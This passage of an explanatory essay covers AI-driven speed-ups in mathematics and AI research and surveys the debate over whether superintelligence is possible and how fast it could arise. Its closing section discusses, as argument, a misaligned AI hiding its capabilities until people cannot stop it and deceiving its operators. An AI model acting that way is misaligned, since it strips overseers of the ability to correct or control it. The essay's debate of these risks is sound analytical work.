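A language model has learned from a vast amount of existing code and mathematics, so its changes to a program are much more likely to work than random edits. Selection is also more reliable than a hunter's choice of whose bow to copy, because every program gets a score quickly. The method is of little use for problems where nobody can write code to score the solutions automatically.

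AlphaEvolve also shows that a large gain on one part can add little to the whole. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made one heavily used piece of code 23 percent faster, which cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1 percent. By Amdahl's law, that code must have taken up only about 5 percent of the training time.

Proofs are harder to improve in this way, because a nearly correct proof proves nothing. *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026), a Russian news article, describes how a later system, AlphaProof Nexus, deals with this. Several AI agents work on a problem in parallel, using Lean to find where a proof fails and then revising it. In the most elaborate version, an evolutionary algorithm coordinates the agents. The system solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each. Two of the nine had been open for 56 years.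 It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences.

The researchers then tried a much simpler agent, in which a language model writes a proof, Lean checks it, and the two steps repeat. It also solved all nine Erdős problems, but cost more on the hardest ones. The researchers had chosen these problems because the elaborate system could solve them, so the comparison, if anything, favored that system. Most of the ability therefore seems to come from the language model and Lean's feedback, while the evolutionary search mainly saves money. However, the sample is only nine problems, and the system's results vary a lot between attempts.

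AlphaProof Nexus did best where Lean's library was already extensive and where it could divide a proof into smaller tasks. This is what Simon's example of a safe whose dials click when set correctly would predict, since the system can confirm each part before starting the next. It could not solve problems that needed a large new theory. The Riemann proof, which runs to 17 million lines, suggests that this was a limit of AlphaProof Nexus and not of AI in general.

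### What machine reasoning costs

The energy used on each task matters much more for a language model than for a person. Each step of reasoning takes roughly as much computing as the one before, so a problem that needs ten times as much reasoning takes about ten times as much energy. Training the model is the closest equivalent to building a brain. The developer does it once, and the energy it takes is spread over every problem the model works on.

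*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimates that each year the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10, while the cost of running benchmarks with the newest models rises by a factor of 3 to 18. Benchmark costs rise despite the falling prices because developers use larger models and let them reason for longer to solve problems that earlier models could not.

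If the fivefold annual fall in price continued and applied to open problems, the attempts that cost Epoch AI $220,000 would cost about $8,800 two years later. That is a big assumption, because the estimate comes from benchmarks, where the answers are known. A lower price also makes more attempts affordable, but they help only if the model has some chance of solving the problem.

### From faster work to finished results

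A valid proof is a finished product, but in most other work a good answer has to go through later stages before anyone benefits, and so do some mathematical results. OpenAI's October papers include faster methods for multiplying matrices, an operation that accounts for most of the computing in AI. *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), a commentary on the release, reports that nobody has yet found a case where the new methods are faster in practice. Their advantage is *asymptotic*, which means that it is certain to appear only when the matrices are large enough, and that size may be far larger than anyone needs.

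Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching increase in downloads (described in MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). Testing, reviewing and deciding what to build may be the bottleneck. Coding activity may also be a poor measure of progress, since AI makes it easy to write more code for the same result. Downloads also depend on how much new software people want, which faster programming does not change.

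AI systems also have difficulty with research that can't be checked automatically. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. The agents had no equivalent of Lean for checking whether their work was good enough. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, and authors may be too critical of someone else's answer to their question.

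#### AI that helps to build AI

Anthropic has reported the widest gap between AI's speed-up of a single task and its speed-up of development as a whole. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company reported a 52-fold speed-up on one task involving the code that trains AI models. Three months later, its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained twofold acceleration of its overall development work. Both results are self-reported, and the task may not be typical, because the speed of code is easy to measure and therefore easy to improve by trial and error.

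In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, released a more independent estimate after spending 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research with access to internal data and staff. According to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's models have improved on an index of benchmark scores 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Some experts had expected a smaller effect. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the report, mentions one forecast of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

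Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Amdahl's law offers one way to reconcile this with the 1.9. Suppose that AI makes a share *p* of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. Then

1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/12) = 1.9

which gives *p* = 0.52. On this reading, AI speeds up about half of the work. Replacing the 12 with the 52 from the training-code task would raise the overall speed-up only from 1.9 to about 2.0.

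This calculation relies too heavily on the figure of 12, which comes from informal polls and interviews. People are not good at judging how long a job would have taken without help. The figure also applies only to the newest model. A few months earlier, staff using an older one had reported about half the gain, so the average over the year must have been well below 12. Research may also have diminishing returns, as it did in the chip industry, in which case much more work would produce only a little more progress even without a bottleneck.

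METR reports seeing no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress. This is compatible with the calculation, because the slow half of the work can shrink as AI takes over more of it. But outsiders can't check the finding properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to the commentary, the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks.

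Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defends the redactions by saying that the details could help other companies speed up, but he accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In his response, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to know exactly how much. He also notes METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

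## The dispute over superintelligence

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design a better one, which could design an even better one. Good called this process an *intelligence explosion*. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic is a mild version of the same feedback, with people still doing much of the work.

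Arguments about Good's idea often confuse the question of whether a machine could be far better than people at nearly all cognitive work with the question of how much it could then achieve, and how fast. Someone can accept that superintelligence is possible and still expect people, slow experiments and scarce materials to limit or delay what it achieves.

### Can anything be "smarter than humans"?

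In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. A squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Nobody has found a scale on which to rank a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla.

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that even if intelligence has many dimensions, one mind can be more intelligent than another by being better in all of them. Playing centre field in baseball takes running, throwing, hitting and several other skills, yet every major league centre fielder is better than the post's author at all of them. A reader objects in the comments that we know what skills baseball requires but understand the components of intelligence much less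 well. That makes it harder to check whether a machine is ahead in all of them, but it doesn't make the idea meaningless.

When each mind is better at something, a ranking depends on how much each problem counts. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the weights

score = Σ 2^(−*K*) × *V*

where *V* is how well the mind does on a problem and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the problem. The sum runs over all problems a computer could pose, and each extra bit halves a problem's weight. Most of these problems would never matter to anyone. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly, suggests counting only the abilities that help to predict and change the real world. On that measure people are far ahead of squirrels, acorns included.

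Kelly also asks why humans couldn't already be at or near the maximum intelligence, since every other physical quantity seems to have a limit. But the existence of a limit doesn't mean humans are close to it, and in chess at least, programs have shown that the best human players were well short of it.

Finally, Kelly expects human-like thought to need something very like human tissue. Any computer could in theory imitate a brain if it had unlimited time and memory, but real computers have neither. He may be right that imitating a brain on silicon would be slow and expensive, but a machine doesn't have to think like a person to solve the same problems. Kelly himself considers different ways of thinking to be AI's main benefit.

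### Does every ability cost another?

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel generalizes the no free lunch theorem into the principle that a gain in one ability brings a loss in another. He compares a superintelligence to an animal that could outcompete every other species in every habitat. One can describe such an animal, but evolution has never produced one. Kelly makes a similar point about a Swiss army knife, which does many jobs but none very well.

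*There are no free lunches* accepts that trade-offs exist but argues that they need not keep machines near the human level. Suppose a mind divides a fixed budget between two abilities. A person with a budget of 10 can have 5 of each, or 8 of one and 2 of the other. A machine with a budget of 100 faces the same trade-off but can have 50 of each and beat the person at both.

Hoel's evidence includes savants, people with an extraordinary talent who have difficulty with much else. The reply is that mental abilities are positively correlated among most people, and that some savants function well in general, which would be hard to explain if trade-offs were built into intelligence itself. This reply is weaker than it seems, because differences in people's overall resources could hide trade-offs between their abilities, as such differences may have hidden a trade-off between brains and guts in the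 Minshan toads.

A better reason to doubt the principle is that software can change itself to suit the task. Someone who would think more creatively with a worse memory can't temporarily switch off part of their memory, but a machine might be able to load one module for chess and another for chemistry, so that each ability's drawbacks apply only while it is in use.

Hoel thinks that specialists would beat any generalist, and in 2017 most AI systems were specialists. Since then, single language models have learned both to write software and to prove theorems. Hoel now accepts that one system can do well at many tasks, but he still doubts that one could be good at everything. Specialists may well remain better in their own fields, but someone has to decide which ones to use and combine their results, and a generalist machine might do that better than a person.

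### Which limits of the brain apply to machines

Many of the limits on human intelligence come from having a body. A brain has to run on the food its owner can find, lose heat through a skull and, in humans, fit through the birth canal of a mother who walks upright. None of this applies to a data centre. Neurons can't shrink much further without producing false signals, and the fastest axons carry signals at roughly 100 metres a second. Signals in optical fibre travel about two million times faster. Computers don't think faster by the same factor, because a single thought may take a huge number of computing steps. Epoch AI, for example, allowed its models 72 hours for each Erdős problem.

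Evolution also selected people for traits other than problem-solving ability. *There are no free lunches* points out that a likeable person can get by on other people's intelligence, and that social life rewards some kinds of bias. Engineers can design for problem-solving alone. They can also build things that evolution could not reach by small steps, such as wheels and steel frames.

Energy remains a constraint, but a financial one. The large computing cluster mentioned earlier draws 2 megawatts, as much as nearly 120,000 human brains. No animal could eat enough to supply that much power. A company can buy it, but still has to decide whether the result is worth the bill. Roughly as in the model of brain size, a developer adds computing power until the next unit costs more than it brings in. If returns diminish in the same way, the best size is still *b*/*c*, but *b* and *c* now depend on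 customers, chips and power prices, and can't be inferred from the mouse goat's skull.

Hardware is also still a limit. *There are no free lunches* argues that the brain's enormous number of parallel connections gives it an advantage over supercomputers in many basic tasks, though it expects engineers to catch up eventually. It concedes that getting and refining raw materials could be the main obstacle for a young machine trying to improve itself. The physical world is slow, and explosive growth in it would take "some pretty complicated postulations". Machines built on silicon still need data, and often have to wait for an experiment to finish.

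### How far thinking can go without new data

Kelly uses the term "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that nobody, however clever, could work out how a cell ages just by reading the existing literature and thinking about it. Experiments on cells take days, months or years to produce results. He also argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. *Against Intelligence* adds that experiments depend on metals, factories and shipping, which have their own delays.

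Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who thinks superintelligence could be extremely dangerous, had replied in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). In a world where the average person has an IQ of 140, the stars begin to flicker, one each second, in a pattern of bright and dim. The message stops after a month and a half, having delivered 4,194,304 bits. People conclude that it may be a picture of objects in a universe with five spatial dimensions. Two more pictures arrive at ten-year intervals, and by the third, people have a fair idea of that universe's physics.

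The story's moral is that even Einstein used what he saw very inefficiently. Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. Each new bit of data can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. Twenty bits could therefore in principle pick out one of a million equally likely theories, and a single webcam frame contains millions of bits.

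But most of those bits are irrelevant to the problem being solved. For an apple near the ground, general relativity differs from Newton's theory by about one part in a billion, while a webcam might locate the apple to within one part in a thousand. Three frames could suggest the theory to a brilliant enough mind but couldn't show that it was right. Yudkowsky accepts that data carry no information about anything they don't correlate with. For example, nobody could learn from a film of an apple whether a new drug damages the liver.

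The ending of the story also supports Kelly more than Yudkowsky may have intended, because the people in it still need some experiments, though remarkably few. They turn out to be living in a simulation, and think so much faster than its makers that half a billion years pass for them in three of the makers' days. Yet they learn their makers' physics by reading reports of experiments, and then trick outside laboratories into making proteins for them.

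Simulation can replace some experiments. Kelly objects that a simulation runs faster than reality only by leaving something out, and that researchers still have to test it against reality. Both points are true, but the omitted details may not matter. The AI weather models described earlier forecast well without representing small, fast changes in the air, but only because they learned from decades of recorded weather. How much a superintelligence could learn without new experiments therefore depends on what people have already measured, which varies greatly between fields.

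### Power and other people

*Against Intelligence* argues that machines would also have to compete with people who already hold power. A superintelligence might be 20 percent better at trading than anyone on Wall Street, but a large bank has inside information, influence over regulators and billions to trade with. People also have an advantage in understanding one another, because they can use their own brains to imagine what another person would feel.

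A commenter under the essay replies that a superintelligence with an internet connection could find security holes in software, or hold millions of persuasive phone conversations at once. The essay's author answers that everyone now gets too many unwanted calls for the phone approach to work, and that by the time a superintelligence exists, the filters will be just as good. This answer assumes that defenders have equally capable systems and install them in time.

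The conclusion of the trading example depends heavily on the figure of 20 percent. A bank's privileges might protect it from a slightly better trader but not from one that detected patterns nobody else could. The bank could also rent the machine. In that case existing power would not hold the machine back, though the bank's owners would get most of the benefit.

### Does human ability lie in brains or in civilisation?

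François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, takes the argument from culture further. In a 2017 essay arguing that an intelligence explosion is impossible, he wrote that "our brains are modules in a cognitive system much larger than ourselves". A gifted child born 10,000 years ago would have had no writing and little knowledge to build on. Chollet infers that improving a single brain, or replacing it with a machine, would not achieve much. If it did, he argues, people with exceptionally high IQs would already have exceptional control over the world.

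Yudkowsky answered Chollet point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works. He argues that the range of human ability is too narrow to support Chollet's inference about superintelligence. If a new mental ability needed ten genetic parts, each carried by half the population, only one person in 1,024 would have them all, too few for natural selection to favour the parts strongly. Complex abilities therefore have to be nearly universal, and a genius has much the same mental machinery as everyone else. The failure of the cleverest chimpanzees to build rockets doesn't show that humans can't build them.

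That is a good objection to treating the smartest humans as a ceiling, but it leaves open how much improved machinery would achieve. The comparison with chimpanzees is less helpful than it looks, because humans differ from them in culture as well as in brains. *Limits to Learning* attributes nearly the whole gap between the two species to culture and claims that the difference in individual intelligence is "small to none". Few of the brain-size studies described earlier would support a claim that extreme.

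AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go in 2017, is a cleaner test. Human players had accumulated knowledge of Go over centuries. The program surpassed them in three days by playing against itself, without using any of their games. MIRI takes this as evidence that a machine can overtake a whole civilisation's work on a problem, and sees no sharp distinction between Go and scientific reasoning. *Limits to Learning* does, because a program that knows the rules of Go can generate unlimited, perfectly realistic games but can't generate realistic clinical trials.

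Both are right about their own examples. Mathematics is like Go because Lean can check a proof without anyone collecting data. AI has advanced very quickly in mathematics. Other fields lie in between, depending on how much of the work a computer can check.

#### What machines inherit

If people needed generations of trial and error to learn to process cassava, machines may need something similar for problems that are new to everyone. *Limits to Learning* illustrates this by asking whether you would rather have an IQ of 200 or all the research papers of the next fifty years, and many people would choose the papers.

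But a machine learns from a large part of what people have written down, including the research papers of the past fifty years. No individual could read more than a small fraction of that. If cumulative culture made humans powerful, a system that absorbs so much of it begins with an enormous advantage.

Machines can also share what they learn without loss. In Henrich's model of Tasmania, a hard skill declined by about 0.5 units a generation among 1,000 learners, because a typical copy fell 8 units short of the original. If copies were perfect and the results of people's experiments varied as much as before, the same skill would rise by about 7.5 units a generation. Human groups can't come close to this, because every newborn has to learn everything again. Yudkowsky thinks slow speech also makes human groups inefficient, and cites a chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players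 who coordinated online with the help of four masters.

Fully connected groups in Derex and Boyd's experiment, which shared everything, lost variety and missed the best solutions. A million copies of one model might likewise all make the same mistake. Much practical knowledge also isn't written down. A Hadza bow maker may know by feel how to correct a slow bow, and laboratory technicians have tricks that never appear in their papers. Copies also can't shorten a ten-year trial, although they could run many trials at once if they had the laboratories.

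Some researchers conclude that machine intelligence will develop socially, as human intelligence did. According to *The Intelligence Explosion*, a blog post about their work, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas argue that every earlier leap in intelligence was social, and that primate intelligence grew with group size rather than with the difficulty of the habitat. However, diet predicts primate brain size more consistently than social life does. A society of machines could also be far more capable than people, so this account changes what a superintelligence might look like but does not rule one out.

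### When improvement feeds on itself

How quickly machines might improve one another has been in dispute since at least 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it in a long series of blog posts, later collected as a book. Yudkowsky's fullest treatment of the question, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), examines how much further a system improves when it reinvests each improvement in its own intelligence.

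He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. In a reactor, each neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons. Let *k* be the average number of new neutrons that each one leads to. Applied to AI, *k* would be the size of the next improvement that each improvement makes possible. If the first gain is 1 unit, the total is

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + …

which adds up to 1/(1 − *k*) when *k* is below 1. With *k* = 0.5 the total gain is 2 units, and with *k* = 0.9 it is 10. When *k* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

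Yudkowsky describes three possibilities. In a "fizzle", *k* is well below 1 because progress needs exponentially more effort. If *w* units of work bring an improvement of only log₂(*w*), then 1,000 units bring 9.97. Adding that improvement to the original 1,000 units and trying again brings 9.98, and further rounds hardly change it. In a "combustion", *k* is slightly above 1, as it has roughly been for the world economy, and AI gradually speeds up growth. In an "explosion", *k* is far above 1, and one system could get far ahead of everyone else.

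The time each round takes matters as much as *k*. The Chicago reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled only every two minutes because a few of the neutrons it relied on appeared after a delay. Without the delay, its output would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same *k*. Chip factories take years to build, so a feedback loop that needs new chips would be slow even if the returns were good. A loop that needs only better programs could be much faster. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines this case, in which software keeps improving on a fixed amount of hardware.

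Chollet expected bottlenecks to make any such growth linear, and gave science as his example. MIRI replies that the world economy has grown exponentially even though each advance exposed new bottlenecks, because people deliberately work around them. This refutes the claim that bottlenecks make growth linear, but exponential growth can still be slow. An economy that grows by 3 percent a year takes 23 years to double. Yudkowsky broadly agrees that science has not sped up recently, and blames human bureaucracy. But research productivity also fell in the chip industry, where companies had strong reasons to avoid waste, which suggests that bureaucracy is not the whole explanation.

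Human evolution provides some evidence about returns, but it is hard to interpret. Yudkowsky interprets the growth of hominid brains as a sign that the fitness return on extra brain tissue was rising, presumably because the tissue was better organised. In the model of brain size, where the best size is *b*/*c*, a threefold increase could mean that the benefit tripled or, equally, that the cost per unit fell to a third, perhaps through a better diet. In González-Forero's model, human-sized brains evolve without direct selection on the brain.

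Yudkowsky and the sceptics disagree about how much experiments would limit faster thinkers. His rough guess is that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster, progress might be 50 times faster, because they would have to wait for experiments. By Amdahl's law, a 50-fold speed-up requires at least 98 percent of today's work to be thinking, unless faster thinkers also find ways to need fewer or smaller experiments, as he expects. The crude calculation for Anthropic put the share at only 52 percent, which would limit the speed-up to about twofold until the rest of the work changed.

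Cunningham and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the feedback loops in AI research are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though they are getting stronger. This fits a *k* below 1. Such a loop can still multiply the effect of each advance several times over, and the multiplier rises steeply as *k* gets close to 1.

### Positions in between

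In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks how much additional intelligence helps when everything else stays the same. He calls this the *marginal returns to intelligence*, by analogy with economics, where a farmer with plenty of workers and little land gains almost nothing from another worker. He expects these returns to depend on the speed of the outside world, the data available, the complexity of the problem, people's rules and habits, and the laws of physics. He rejects both the idea that a superintelligence would transform the world within days and the idea that the physical world would cancel out most of its advantage.

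Amodei predicts that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, a speed-up of about ten times. He argues that a small number of talented scientists make many of the important discoveries, often repeatedly, and that some discoveries could have come decades earlier. By Amdahl's law, the slow steps would have to take no more than a tenth of the time the whole work takes now. Better choice of experiments might achieve that in the laboratory, but it seems harder in the treatment of slow diseases, where researchers have to wait to see how patients fare. Amodei runs a company that sells AI, which gives him an interest in optimistic forecasts, though this one includes many limits on what AI could do.

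Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) expect much slower change in *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity, which transformed factories only after owners had spent decades reorganising the buildings and the work. A new AI method has to become a useful product, and then people and organisations have to adopt it, and each stage has its own speed limit. The limits are strict in medicine and some other fields because mistakes there are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that biology is the main limit on human performance, since tools have made people far more powerful without any change in the brain. AI may have little room to improve on human performance at some problems. They predict that it will not forecast elections much better than trained teams of people, because the outcome depends so much on chance.

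The two essays disagree less about intelligence itself than about the outside constraints on its use. The finding that AI raised coding activity far more than software releases supports Narayanan and Kapoor. But the factories in their analogy had to wait for builders to install new machinery, whereas a company can start using a better model the day it comes out. The analogy probably works best for hospitals and power grids and worst for AI research itself, where the developers are also the users and need few outside approvals.

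### Danger without unlimited ability

A machine could be dangerous without being able to solve every problem. To win a contest, one side only has to do better than the other, and the best chess programs beat every human without having solved chess. *There are no free lunches* concedes to Kelly that intelligence can't be infinite and probably won't grow exponentially. It argues that a machine whose goals conflict with ours could still be a serious threat if it were far ahead in a fairly short list of abilities, such as planning, persuasion and finding weaknesses in software. The threat could arise even if growth were slow, because a machine that understood its situation might hide how capable it was until people could no longer stop it.

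This argument doesn't rely on the sufficiency claim. It also doesn't require the machine to build laboratories or factories on its own, because people would want its help and would connect it to theirs. Many of the objections about slow experiments therefore don't apply to it, since a machine that can't cure cancer by thought alone might still be able to deceive its operators.

Sceptics have several answers. *Limits to Learning* argues that nobody succeeds at an unprecedented task, such as taking over the world, without failing first, and that these failures would be conspicuous enough to give people time to react. This is reasonable, but the argument from culture weakens it. A machine could learn a good deal from detailed written accounts of frauds, break-ins and coups without attempting any itself. Early failures would also help only if people acted on the warning.

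A reader of *There are no free lunches* argues that many machines would have similar abilities, and that those which cooperated openly would pull ahead and restrain the rest. The author replies that machines would cooperate only until one of them saw a chance to exploit the others. The reader answers that groups which punish cheats tend to outcompete groups which don't. Human history contains examples of both exploited alliances and successful groups that punished cheats, but neither explains why an alliance of machines would look after people.

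Kelly admits that he could be wrong, and supports work on making AI friendly. But he compares superintelligence to an asteroid strike, which is worth some preparation but should not govern policy. Astronomers can estimate the odds of a strike from craters and from the orbits they track. Kelly has no such record, and his low estimate relies mainly on arguments that intelligence has many dimensions and can't solve problems by itself. Both arguments could be correct even if a machine were good enough at the things that matter in a conflict.

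Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a capable system gains power only when people give it access to money, machinery and other computers, so they would focus on limiting that access and making institutions harder to damage. *There are no free lunches* predicts that people will hand over control anyway, because a capable machine would be so useful and would seem to share their values.
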